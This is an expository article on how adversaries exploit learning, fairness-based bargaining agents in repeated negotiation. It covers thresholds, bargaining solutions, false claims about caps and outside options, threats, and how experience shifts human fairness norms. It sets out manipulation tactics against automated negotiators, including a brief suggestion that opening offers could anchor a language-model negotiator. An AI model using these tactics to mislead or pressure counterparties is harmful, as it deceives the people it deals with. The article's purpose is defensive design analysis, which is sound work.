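# How adversaries exploit fairness-based bargaining agents in repeated negotiation

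## What a fairness-based bargaining agent is and what it means to exploit one

A fairness-based bargaining agent is a computer program that accepts any offer that meets a payoff it currently treats as good enough and refuses the rest. Many such agents also learn, raising this standard after a run of good rounds and lowering it after a run of bad ones. Learning helps the agent negotiate with partners it has no information about. It also lets an opponent influence the standard, because whoever makes the offers supplies the experience from which the agent learns.

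### Dividing 10 units every round

A simple repeated game can define the terms. In each round, two parties divide a new 10 units of something both value, such as money or computing time. The opponent proposes a division, and the agent accepts or refuses. If the agent accepts, each side gets its proposed share. If it refuses, both get 0 for that round. The agent's share always comes first, so (1, 9) gives the agent 1 and the opponent 9.

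A party's *disagreement payoff* is what it gets in a round without a deal, here 0 for both sides. The *acceptance threshold* α (many papers call it the aspiration level) is the lowest payoff the agent currently treats as good enough. With α = 4, the agent accepts offers of 4, 5 or 6 and refuses 3. The *fairness reference point* is the division the agent regards as fair and measures offers against, say (5, 5). The threshold and the reference point are separate, but they are easy to confuse because a natural design starts α at 5, the agent's own share at the reference point. The threshold can then fall to 4 or to 1 while the agent still regards (5, 5) as fair.

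Because the game repeats, it matters how much each side cares about later rounds. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a unit that arrives one round later. With δ = 0.9, a unit is worth 0.9 now if it arrives next round and 0.81 if it arrives the round after. An income of 5 units a round forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 at δ = 0.9, but only 10 at δ = 0.5. A patient opponent has a δ close to 1.

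An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. A refusal is inefficient because both sides would prefer (5, 5) to (0, 0). Every accepted division that hands out all 10 units is efficient, however unequal the shares, so (1, 9) is as efficient as (5, 5).

The idea behind the threshold comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon described what was later called *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that meets the threshold instead of looking for the best one. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 then both count as satisfactory, although anyone would prefer $25,000. Simon replied to this objection that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to respond to each before he sees the next. The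 best acceptance price for such a seller equals what he can expect to get if he rejects today's offer and sets his later prices optimally, but calculating it requires virtually complete information about future offers. Simon suggested that a seller without that information will start quite high, watch what offers come in and adjust. More generally, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

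The house seller has two advantages over the agent. He still has the house after refusing an offer, whereas the agent permanently loses its share of that round's 10 units. His offers also come from a market, so if nobody bids above $12,000, he has learned something about what the house is worth, and lowering the price makes sense. In the divide-10 game, a single opponent picks every offer, so repeated offers of 1 may show only that the opponent wants the agent to expect 1.

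### Why a designer would choose such an agent

The main attraction of a satisficing agent is how little it has to know. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) considers settings in which an agent knows its own actions and sees its own payoffs, but does not know what other agents do or earn, or even that they exist. A satisficing agent can run in these settings because it needs only its last action, its last payoff and one stored number, the threshold, whereas methods that model the opponent from its past moves cannot.

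The other attraction is that such agents can reach cooperation where round-by-round best response does not. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting yields more in any single round whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 2 against 0), so two players who each choose the best response for the round end up with 2 each. If both players instead have a threshold of 2.5, mutual defection satisfies neither. If only one defects, 5 satisfies the defector but 0 does not satisfy the cooperator, who keeps changing moves. Only mutual cooperation satisfies both players, so it is the only outcome at which neither changes moves.

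*Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) tested this in a larger version of the dilemma, in which each agent splits a budget between a private goal and a group goal. Everyone earns 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes, but contributing nothing is always the best choice for a single round. Agents using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, mostly settled on contributing nothing. Agents that formed beliefs about the others did no better. In groups of five, the average payoff was 0.5 when these agents chose at random, and it fell to 0.36 and then to 0.012 as they more consistently chose the action with the highest expected payoff. Pairs of satisficing agents usually reached full contribution or came close to it.

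This is decent evidence, but for a fairly narrow claim. The satisficing agents were playing against copies of themselves, and their thresholds started high. In the two-agent runs, they started between 1.5 and 2, above any payoff available from full cooperation. The advantage also shrank as agents were added. With ten agents and a moderate number of choices each, the average payoff fell towards 0.5. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than 60 years of research and concluded that satisficing is typically inferior to optimization under risk, where the agent knows the odds, but can be highly effective under uncertainty. This counts in favour of the design, because facing an unfamiliar opponent is clearly a case of uncertainty. Some basic questions about learners of this type remain open. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility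 Measurements. Part A* (2025) mentions only one earlier method of this kind that allows for noisy payoffs, although payoffs are noisy in many engineering applications.

In a companion paper, *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining*, Stimpson and Goodrich point out that an agent that always plays the same action cannot both avoid exploitation and be sure of an efficient result against a copy of itself. Fixed thresholds have much the same problem, which is a reason to let the threshold move. Two agents that each insist on 6 of the 10 units will never agree, while an agent that always accepts 1 unit will always get a deal but will probably never be offered more. A threshold that starts high and falls slowly is a compromise, but the opponent influences how far it falls.

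### Two benchmarks for exploitation

Researchers use "exploitation" in two senses. One is holding an agent below its *security level*, or maximin value, which is the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Each action has a worst possible payoff, and the security level is the highest of these. Crandall and Goodrich call a learning algorithm secure if, with high probability, its long-run average payoff is at least its security level minus some small margin, regardless of how the other agents behave.

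In the divide-10 game, the opponent can always offer 0, which leaves the agent with 0 whether it accepts or refuses. The agent's security level is therefore 0, and it can never get less than that because no offer is negative. So every program is secure in this game, including one that accepts every offer and one that refuses every offer, and a designer would learn nothing from a proof of security.

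The security benchmark is more demanding when the agent has an outside option. Suppose an outside buyer will pay the agent 3 units in any round without a deal. The agent can then guarantee itself 3 by refusing every offer, so its security level is 3. If its threshold has sunk to 1 and it accepts 1 every round, it loses 2 units a round compared with never negotiating. The definition still covers only the long run. For a party with δ = 0.9, the first 22 rounds account for about 90 per cent of the value of a steady income, and an algorithm could do badly in all of them and still count as secure.

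The other benchmark is the agent's fair share. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, explains it with four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above, played by programs that can read each other's code. Mutual defection throughout gives (8, 8) and mutual cooperation throughout gives (12, 12). The opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the agent cooperates in all four, which gives (9, 14). If the agent refuses, the opponent defects throughout. Defecting guarantees the agent 2 a round, so its security level over the four rounds is 8, and accepting 9 meets that standard. But the agent would then gain 1 unit over mutual defection and the opponent 6. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, because opponents who can read its code would otherwise offer it only this bargain.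 He calls an agent exploitable, relative to a given fair bargain, if it accepts an outcome in which it does worse than that bargain while its opponent does better.

The same thing happens in the divide-10 game when the threshold falls to 1. The opponent offers (1, 9) in every round and the agent always accepts. The agent gets 1 unit a round more than its security level, so it is secure by Crandall and Goodrich's definition. But it gets 4 units a round less than a fair share of 5, and at δ = 0.9 its income is worth 10 instead of 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a roughly similar distinction between harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off than before, and mutually beneficial exploitation, where both parties gain but on terms that most philosophers think are in some way unfair. The exploitation of the agent at (1, 9) is mutually beneficial in this sense.

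Anyone judging whether an agent is safe to use has to check which benchmark a claim about exploitation uses. When Stimpson and Goodrich report that their satisficing algorithm usually avoids exploitation by selfish agents, they mean that it learns to contribute nothing to a group that contributes nothing. Its payoff is then 0, the most it can get from such a group, compared with 1 under full cooperation. This is a reasonable claim about security, but it does not cover an opponent who leaves the agent slightly better off than no deal and keeps the rest of the gains.

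An agent can roughly estimate its security level from its own payoffs, but to judge its fair share it must also know roughly what the opponent gets. An offer of 1 could be part of a (1, 9) split of 10 units or a (1, 1) split of 2. An agent in the minimal-information setting, where satisficing is most attractive, cannot tell these apart.

### Hard bargaining and honest disagreement

An agent that gets less than its fair share has not always been exploited. For example, an opponent might offer 2, 3 and 4 in the first three rounds, which the agent refuses, and then 5 in every later round, which the agent accepts. At δ = 0.9, each side gets 0.9³ × 50, or about 36.5, instead of the 50 it would have got from an immediate even split. Under Yudkowsky's definition, this is hard bargaining that leaves both sides worse off, not exploitation.

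Suppose instead that the agent gives way after the same three refusals and accepts 1 from then on. The opponent's income is now worth 0.9³ × 90, or about 65.6, and the agent's about 7.3. By holding out, the opponent has earned more than the 50 it would have had from fair dealing, at the agent's expense. An impatient opponent would have done worse by holding out, since at δ = 0.5 the same course is worth 2.25, against 10 for an even split from the start. This is hard for the agent because the hard bargainer and the exploiter can make identical offers in the first three rounds. They differ in where α ends up, which depends partly on the agent's own learning rule.

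Exploitation is harder to distinguish from honest disagreement about what is fair. Suppose the opponent spends 2 units every round to bring the 10 to the table. It may sincerely think that the costs should come off first, which leaves 4 units for each side and a division of (4, 6). An agent that ignores the costs regards (5, 5) as fair. By that standard, accepting (4, 6) makes the agent exploitable, even though the opponent may be acting in good faith. But an opponent with no costs could make the same claim. Yudkowsky therefore focuses on incentives rather than motives, because an agent that simply gives in to a different idea of fairness rewards other agents for skewing theirs. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a formal treatment of his proposal, gives each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited, so exploitation in this sense is always relative to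 someone's reference point.

Not every demand rests on a defensible principle of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term normative disagreement for cases where the designers of two agents have trained them on inconsistent but defensible principles for sharing gains. Its test for excluding indefensible principles is whether any impartial principle, one that ignores which player is which, would favour the outcome. Given a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11), none would favour (1, 11), which has the lower total, the greater inequality and the worse result for the worst-off player. In the divide-10 game without costs, an impartial principle that allows (1, 9) must equally allow (9, 1). Such a principle could support taking turns, which averages 5 each, but it does not justify the opponent taking 9 every time.

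An agent can do worse by being too strict about which fairness principles it accepts, or by being too flexible. In one of Stastny and colleagues' experiments, a game of collecting coins on a grid, an agent trained on one impartial principle treated some moves by an agent following another as cheating and punished them. Cooperation improved markedly when the researchers built agents that could switch between principles. But an agent willing to maximize either the total payoff or a measure that also penalizes inequality will end up maximizing the second whenever its counterpart accepts nothing else.

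## Choosing what the agent counts as fair

A designer has to decide what the agent counts as fair before the agent can judge offers. In the divide-10 game, an even split seemed the obvious choice because both parties could use all 10 units and neither had an alternative if they failed to agree. Many negotiations are less symmetrical. One party may have another buyer waiting, or may be able to use only part of what is being divided. The agent may have only the opponent's word for these facts, and if they are false, its reference point for fairness will be unreliable.

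### Four candidates

Suppose the two parties now divide 100 units. The agent's payoff is x and the opponent's is y. Their disagreement payoffs are a and b, both initially 0.

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the possible deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, (x − a)(y − b). Here the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* from a different set of axioms. Let X be the most the agent could get without pushing the opponent below b, and Y the most the opponent could get without pushing the agent below a. The solution is the efficient deal at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so that (x − a)/(X − a) = (y − b)/(Y − b). With X = Y = 100, this is again 50 each.

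The *egalitarian solution* is the largest deal in which both parties gain the same amount, x − a = y − b. It also gives each party 50, but it makes sense only if their gains are in comparable units.

The fourth candidate is the agent's own past payoffs. A simple version is a running average, r = (k·r₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ)/(k + n), where r₀ is the starting value, p₁ to pₙ are the payoffs so far, and k is the weight on the starting value, measured in rounds. The agent can compute this average without any information about the opponent, so it is the natural choice for the minimal-information agents that Crandall and Goodrich had in mind.

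### What a false claim does to each solution

Suppose the 100 units are hours on a shared server. The opponent falsely tells the agent that its account can never receive more than 50 of them, and the agent believes this.

The Nash solution stays at 50 each, since that split is still allowed and still gives the largest product. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the agent's fair share falls to 33.3. The agent's largest possible gain is now 50 and the opponent's is still 100, so the opponent should get twice as much. If the opponent claims a cap of 30 instead, the Nash product is still rising when x reaches the cap, so the Nash solution gives the agent 30. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the hours in the ratio 30 to 100, which leaves the agent 23.1.

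The opponent could also drop the cap and claim an outside option worth 40. The Nash product is then x(60 − x), and the agent gets 30. The opponent gets the 40 it claimed plus half of the remaining 60. The table gives the agent's fair share in hours for these claims and a few others.

| What the agent believes | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 50 | 50 | 50 |
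| The agent can get at most 80 | 50 | 44.4 | 50 |
| The agent can get at most 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| The agent can get at most 30 | 30 | 23.1 | 30 |
| The opponent has an outside option of 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| There are only 60 hours to divide | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Each hour is worth half as much to the opponent as to the agent | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |

None of the three solutions protects the agent against every claim. The Nash solution does best overall, but it only protects against moderate lies about the cap. If the opponent claims a cap below 50, the agent's Nash share equals that cap, so a claimed cap of 10 gives the agent 10, compared with 9.1 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

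Claims about outside options work equally well against all three. Unless a cap applies, the agent's share is 50 + (a − b)/2, so each unit the opponent falsely adds to its outside option lowers the agent's share by half a unit. The opponent may not even have to lie. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes the disagreement point as the result of the fallback strategies the two players choose, so an opponent can move it by committing to a harmful fallback. If the opponent credibly threatens that a failed negotiation will leave the agent 20 units worse off and the opponent 10 units worse off, the Nash solution gives the agent 45 units instead of 50. Such a threat raises the opponent's share whenever it would hurt the agent more than the opponent.

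### Why the solutions react differently

Most of the table follows from the axioms each solution satisfies, which Xu and Yoshihara (2004) list in *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems*. For caps, the important axiom is *contraction independence*, better known as Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires a solution to pick the same deal as before if that deal is still possible after others are ruled out. The Nash and egalitarian solutions satisfy it, but Kalai-Smorodinsky does not. A cap of 50 rules out only deals that give the agent more than 50, so a solution that satisfies the axiom still picks the even split. A cap of 30 rules out the even split too, so the axiom no longer guarantees that outcome.

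Kalai-Smorodinsky instead satisfies a monotonicity axiom, under which a party whose options improve should never get less. A designer might want both monotonicity and independence, but no solution can satisfy both if it also meets three basic conditions: it is weakly efficient (no other deal is better for both parties), symmetric, and unaffected by the units in which each party measures its payoffs. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls solutions that meet these conditions standard. The Nash solution is the only standard solution that satisfies independence, and Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only one that satisfies monotonicity.

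Monotonicity is reasonable when the facts are true. If the agent really cannot use more than 50 hours, there is a decent argument that the opponent, who could use all 100, has more at stake and should get more. But if the agent relies on Kalai-Smorodinsky and cannot check the facts, the opponent has a reason to invent such a cap, and any cap below 100 works. Lies that don't change either party's largest possible gain are less useful to the opponent. Xu and Yoshihara show that Kalai-Smorodinsky satisfies a weaker form of contraction independence that covers exactly these cases.

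Nothing similar protects the agent from a false outside option. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) derives that solution partly from the axiom that a party should not do worse when its outside option improves. Most people would want this when the outside option is real.

The last row of the table depends on *scale invariance*, which means that multiplying all of one party's payoffs by a constant doesn't change how the hours are divided. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions have this property. The egalitarian solution lacks it because it compares the two parties' gains directly, so an opponent who claims to get half as much out of each hour can ask for twice as many hours.

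The egalitarian solution also fails the efficiency axiom, which may be an advantage here. With a cap of 30, the largest deal with equal gains is (30, 30), and 40 hours go unused. By lying, the opponent ends up with 20 fewer hours than in the even split. If the designer removes this waste by giving the spare hours to whoever can use them, the result is (30, 70), and the opponent again gains by lying.

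### Learning the payoffs instead of asking for them

An agent that could observe the payoffs would not have to rely on the opponent's claims. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) studied how quickly two players can learn the egalitarian solution when neither knows the game at the start, in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*. Each combination of actions gives both players random rewards from a fixed distribution. In the egalitarian solution, each player's gain is measured from their security level, and any surplus that cannot be shared equally goes to the player who can use it.

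Their algorithm keeps an average reward for every combination of actions, with a margin of error that shrinks as the players try that combination more often. It then uses the highest rewards consistent with the data to estimate both security levels and compute the egalitarian solution for this optimistic version of the game. The solution needs to mix at most two combinations of actions, so the algorithm can check every pair and keep the best. In one example, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself only 0.3, but the two can earn just over 0.9 each by taking turns defecting.

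*Regret* here means the total payoff a player loses compared with playing the egalitarian solution from the start. After T rounds, the algorithm's regret is of order T^(2/3), apart from a small logarithmic factor, and Tossou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Ignoring constants, the average loss is about 0.1 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 per round over a million. Learning is this slow because a tiny error in estimating the rewards can drastically change the solution. For example, the data may fit both a game whose solution gives each player slightly more than 0.5 and a game whose solution gives one player 0.5 and the other 1. A player who picks the wrong game can lose almost half a unit per round.

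This is a strong result, but it rules out false claims by assuming that both players run the same algorithm and see all the actions and rewards after every round. Against any other opponent, the algorithm aims only for its security level, which is 0 in the divide-100 game. If the agent had to learn the opponent's rewards from the opponent's own reports, it would again be vulnerable to false claims.

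### A reference point built from past payoffs

An opponent can manipulate the running average by limiting the agent's payoffs, even though the agent knows its own payoffs and can't be lied to about them. If the opponent never offers more than 20, no payoff exceeds 20, and the starting value counts for less each round.

Suppose r₀ = 50 and k = 4, and the opponent offers 20 in every round. If the agent accepts every offer, its reference point falls towards 20, reaching 35 after 4 rounds and 26 after 16. If it refuses every offer, its reference point falls faster and towards 0. It reaches 200/10 = 20 after 6 rounds, at which point the offer already looks fair, and 10 after 16. Checking the record wouldn't prevent either fall, because the record is accurate.

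If the agent recorded offers instead of payoffs, it would no longer be penalized for refusing, but the opponent chooses the offers too. The agent could also record offers that other parties make or receive, which helps if the opponent does not control them.

Payoff-based learning can lead to unfair results even when neither side is trying to exploit the other. In *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games*, Freeborn simulated pairs of simple learners who each demand a share of a resource and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Each player becomes more likely to repeat a demand the more it has earned from it, and occasionally tries a new demand at random. If a large demand happens to pay off early for one player, that player keeps making it. The other earns nothing when it demands more than what is left, so it learns to ask for little, and the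 first player has no reason to ask for less. Over 10,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds each, the basic version of these learners wasted about 22 per cent of the resource on average, and many pairs got stuck in inefficient and unfair outcomes.

### How people's sense of fairness shifts

People's standards of fairness also change with experience. In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange* (2013), Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague had 127 people respond to 60 offers each in the *ultimatum game*, which has the same rules as a single round of the divide-10 game. Each offer was a share of $20. Participants believed that every offer came from a new partner, but the researchers drew the offers at random around an average of $4, $8 or $12. One group of 34 got 30 low offers and then 30 medium ones, while another group of 31 got 30 high offers and then the same medium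 ones. In the second half, the group that had started with low offers rejected offers of $6 to $8 less often than the other group and felt happier about them.

The researchers modelled each person's norm with the same running average as above, with r₀ = $10 and k = 4. After 30 offers averaging $4, this norm is about $4.70, and after 30 offers averaging $12 it is about $11.80. They then valued each offer at its dollar amount minus a penalty for falling short of the norm. The median penalty they estimated was $1.75 per dollar of shortfall, so an offer of $6 is worth 6 to someone used to low offers and about −4 to someone used to high ones. A theory in which people dislike only inequality itself cannot explain this difference, because a $6 offer out of $20 is equally unequal for both groups.

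Market experience has a similar effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler suggested in 1986 that terms people first see as unfair can in time become the terms they use for comparison. Herz and Taubinsky tested this idea in *What Makes a Price Fair?* (2018), in three experiments with 444 people. In the main experiment, participants first spent 15 rounds in one of two markets. The average offer was 78 of 100 chips when two proposers competed for one responder, and 31 when two responders competed for one proposer's offer. Everyone then played 15 rounds of a one-to-one ultimatum game with changing partners, in which responders stated the lowest offer they would accept.

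In the first of these rounds, responders from the bad market asked for at least 36 chips on average, and those from the good market asked for at least 49. Averaged over all 15 rounds, the gap was still about 10 chips, although significant only at the 10 per cent level. Both groups were willing to accept much less than the 75 chips they needed to earn as much as the proposer, for whom each chip was worth three times as much.

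Herz and Taubinsky fitted a model in which a responder feels entitled to a share r of the total earnings and dislikes falling short of it with strength β. The lowest acceptable offer is then 300βr/(2βr + β + 1) chips. If β is 0.67 for everyone, the estimated r is about 0.4 after the bad market and 0.6 after the good one. But a model in which r stays at 0.5 and β differs (0.46 after the bad market, 0.94 after the good one) fits equally well, so it's unclear whether the bad market changed what people thought was fair or only how much they minded unfairness. Either change would help an opponent who wants the responder to accept lower offers.

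The other two experiments separated the effect of people's own payoffs from the effect of the offers they had seen, by switching some participants' roles and showing others the average offers in both markets. Observed offers accounted for 50 to 75 per cent of the total effect, and people's own payoffs for the rest. An opponent may therefore be able to change what the other side counts as fair partly through the deals it lets that side see. An opening offer might anchor a negotiator built on a language model in a similar way.

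Both studies show that people's standards shift with experience, but neither tested how far a single determined adversary could push them. There is also evidence that incentives can undo the shift. In *Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993), 16 groups of 12 people played a game in which two players make simultaneous demands and both get nothing if the demands are incompatible. One role could get at most 10 lottery tickets and the other at most 5. The egalitarian solution was (4.1, 4.1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (6.8, 3.4), the Nash solution (8.4, 2.9), and the deal with the largest total (9.9, 2.1).

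Ten practice rounds against a computer led people to start near whichever of these four deals the researchers had chosen. But over the next 40 rounds, groups trained on the egalitarian deal or the one with the largest total drifted towards deals at which neither player could gain by changing its own demand. When the researchers then asked participants what was fair, the typical answer closely matched what their group had ended up doing.

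This is only partly reassuring. The drift happened because the researchers had blurred the boundary between possible and impossible demands, which left only a small range of stable deals. Binmore and colleagues point out that without the blurring, every efficient deal that both sides prefer to disagreement is stable. The divide-100 game has a sharp boundary, so incentives would do little to raise a lowered standard again.

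### What to verify before fixing the reference point

How much the agent has to check depends on which solution the designer picks. For the Nash and egalitarian solutions in the divide-100 game, it only needs to establish the total, the outside options, and that an even split is possible. It doesn't need to know whether it could also have got 80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires the true maximum for both parties, which is usually harder to find out. When much of the information comes from the opponent, this is a good reason to prefer the Nash solution, or the egalitarian solution if both sides' gains are in money.

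Claims about the set of possible deals are often the easiest to test. If the agent has ever received 50 hours, its account is not capped at 30. Otherwise it can ask whoever runs the server, or request 60 hours and see whether the system refuses. To check payoffs, the agent needs the size of the total and each side's costs, preferably from records or logs that the opponent cannot edit. An opponent who understates the total by 40 hours gains as much as one who invents an outside option of 40. Even if both sides agree on the facts, an honest opponent may prefer a different solution.

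Outside options are probably the hardest to check, because the party making the claim usually holds the evidence. A written bid from a named buyer is better evidence than a bare assertion, which counts for very little. But an agent that disbelieves every claim will lose some good deals. Suppose the opponent claims an outside option of 60. If the claim is true, the Nash solution gives the agent 20, and insisting on 50 means no deal and a payoff of 0. If it is false, and the opponent would rather accept an even split than get nothing, insisting yields 50. In a single round, insisting is better if the claim has less than a 60 per cent chance of being true. The case for insisting is stronger in repeated play, because conceding to unverified claims encourages more of them.

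## Setting the acceptance threshold and the rule that moves it

After choosing a reference point, a designer has to decide where the acceptance threshold α starts and how quickly it moves. Research on satisficing agents mostly favours starting α above the agent's fair share and lowering it slowly. In most of this research, the agents play against copies of themselves, so the advice may not hold against an opponent who is trying to push the threshold down.

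### The algorithm step by step

The basic rule comes from Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998), who studied two satisficing players in repeated games with two actions each. Stimpson and Goodrich extended it to any number of players and actions. In their version, each round has three steps:

1. The agent plays an action and receives a payoff r.
2. If r is at least α, the agent plays the same action in the next round. Otherwise it picks its next action at random, with every action equally likely.
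3. The agent replaces α with λα + (1 − λ)r.

The retention weight λ is the share of the old threshold that the agent keeps. If α = 4 and r = 2, the new threshold is 3.6 with λ = 0.8 and 3.98 with λ = 0.99. The papers call λ the learning rate, although a higher λ means slower learning.

In the 1998 version, a dissatisfied player switches only with some probability, which depends on how far the payoff fell short. The thresholds also occasionally shift at random, or "tremble". Ray and colleagues proved that if the thresholds move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

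The prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects, shows how this happens. Suppose players A and B follow the 2003 rule, both start at α = 3.5, and λ = 0.8. This is one possible run:

| Round | Thresholds (A, B) | Moves (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50, 3.50 | defect, defect | 2, 2 | neither |
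| 2 | 3.20, 3.20 | defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | A |
| 3 | 3.56, 2.56 | defect, defect | 2, 2 | neither |
| 4 | 3.25, 2.45 | cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | B |
| 5 | 2.60, 2.96 | defect, defect | 2, 2 | neither |
| 6 | 2.48, 2.77 | cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | both |

Both players now cooperate in every later round, and their thresholds climb towards 3.

The agent in the divide-10 game has an easier choice, because it sees each offer before responding and can accept any that meets α. Its threshold still moves as in step 3. A refusal gives a payoff of 0, so every refusal multiplies α by λ. With λ = 0.9, a threshold of 5 falls to 4.5 after one refusal and 4.05 after two, and a patient opponent can work out how long it would have to wait before the agent accepts any given offer.

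### Why the threshold should start high and move slowly

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma start at 1.5 instead, and both defect in the first round. They get 2 each, which satisfies both, so they defect forever and never find out that they could have had 3.

Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, found the same pattern in simulations of a closely related learner. They used the payoffs above, except that mutual cooperation yielded 4. Pairs whose aspiration levels started below 2 settled on mutual defection, while those that started higher reached cooperation.

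An occasional mistake can move a pair whose thresholds started too low from mutual defection to cooperation, provided the thresholds change slowly. Suppose both players are defecting with thresholds of 2, λ is 0.9, and a dissatisfied player always switches to the other action. A cooperates by mistake, so A gets 0 and B gets 5, and the thresholds move to 1.8 and 2.3. A goes back to defecting. Mutual defection no longer satisfies B, so B tries cooperating and gets 0 while A gets 5. The thresholds are now 2.14 and 2.04. The next time both defect, neither is satisfied, and both switch to cooperation. With λ = 0.8, B's threshold would have ended at 1.98, and B would have accepted mutual defection again. Tanabe and Masuda derive the exact condition, which for these payoffs is λ above about 0.816.

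Even if a threshold starts high, it can fall too fast for the players to reach the good outcome. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, turned this into a bound on λ. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players while their thresholds are between 2 and 3. Payoffs differ by at most 5, so a threshold falls by at most 5(1 − λ) per round. With λ = 0.99, that is 0.05, and the thresholds need at least 20 rounds to fall from 3 to 2. If both players choose at random in half of those rounds, they have a 1 in 4 chance of both cooperating each time, so the chance that they fail to do so in all ten is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. With λ = 0.9, the fall could take as little as two rounds, and the chance of failure would be 75 per cent.

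These are worst-case figures, and Crandall and Goodrich say their bound is quite pessimistic for many games. But the problem grows quickly with the number of players. Five players with two actions each have only a 1 in 32 chance of choosing a particular combination of actions at random, so λ has to be much closer to 1.

A designer also needs to know how high the threshold should start. Crandall and Goodrich require the players' thresholds to start jointly above the efficient outcomes, and each threshold to be at least the average of that player's possible payoffs. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs can estimate the highest and lowest during an exploration period. This is sensible with a cooperative partner, but an opponent in the divide-10 game could offer at most 2 throughout that period, and the agent would then start its threshold far too low.

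The algorithm has two other weaknesses, even against copies of itself. If one action always gives an agent a fairly good payoff whatever the others do, the agent may settle for it and never find an outcome better for everyone. And because the threshold starts high only once, the agent may not adapt if the game later changes. Crandall and Goodrich added trembles to address this, and a designer could also have the agent learn when to reset its threshold.

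### The 2003 simulations

Stimpson and Goodrich tested the algorithm in the budget-splitting game described earlier. Each agent has M units and can contribute from 0 to M of them to the group. An agent that contributes u gets (average contribution − k·u)/(M(1 − k)), where a higher k makes it more attractive to keep units for the private goal. With two agents, M = 10 and k = 0.6, if one agent contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, the contributor gets −0.25 and the other gets 1.25. Each unit contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.025 and raises the other agent's by 0.125.

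In the two-agent runs, k was 0.6, M went up to 20, and λ was 0.95 or 0.99. Each result was an average over 500 games. Payoffs fell as M grew but stayed fairly high at both values of λ, because when the agents missed full contribution, they usually stopped at outcomes close to it.

Larger groups did worse, even with λ = 0.99. This fits the bound above, since a larger group has to find a satisfactory combination by chance before the thresholds fall too far.

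The Q-learning agents mostly ended up contributing nothing, even though they played an easier version with only two choices each. They played in groups of 2, 3 or 10, with 200 runs of 10,000 rounds. Stimpson and Goodrich tried other learning rates, discount factors and values of M, and let the agents condition on everyone's previous contributions, but none of this helped much, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the result. They left out more advanced algorithms on the grounds that these aim for the one-shot equilibrium, where no player can gain in a single round by changing only its own action. In this game, that means contributing nothing. Because those algorithms weren't tested, the simulations don't show that satisficing beats every alternative.

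### Against opponents who never contribute

Stimpson and Goodrich also proved that a satisficing agent will probably learn to contribute nothing if nobody else ever contributes. In the two-agent example with M = 10, the agent's payoff is 0 if it contributes 0, −0.025 if it contributes 1, and −0.25 if it contributes 10. Its threshold starts at 0 or higher and falls. While the threshold is between 0 and −0.025, contributing nothing is the only choice that satisfies the agent, and if it tries that choice, it sticks with it. If it doesn't try it before the threshold reaches −0.025, it might settle on contributing 1 and lose 0.025 a round indefinitely.

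The window lasts at least T = log((M − 1)/M)/log λ − 1 rounds. Each random choice has a 1 in M + 1 chance of being 0, so the agent learns to contribute nothing with probability at least 1 − (M/(M + 1))^T. The table gives this bound for M = 10, along with the agent's rough settling time, which is proportional to 1/|log λ|.

| λ | Minimum window (rounds) | Guaranteed chance of learning to contribute 0 | Time scale (rounds) |
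|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 10% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 60% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 104 | over 99.9% | 1,000 |

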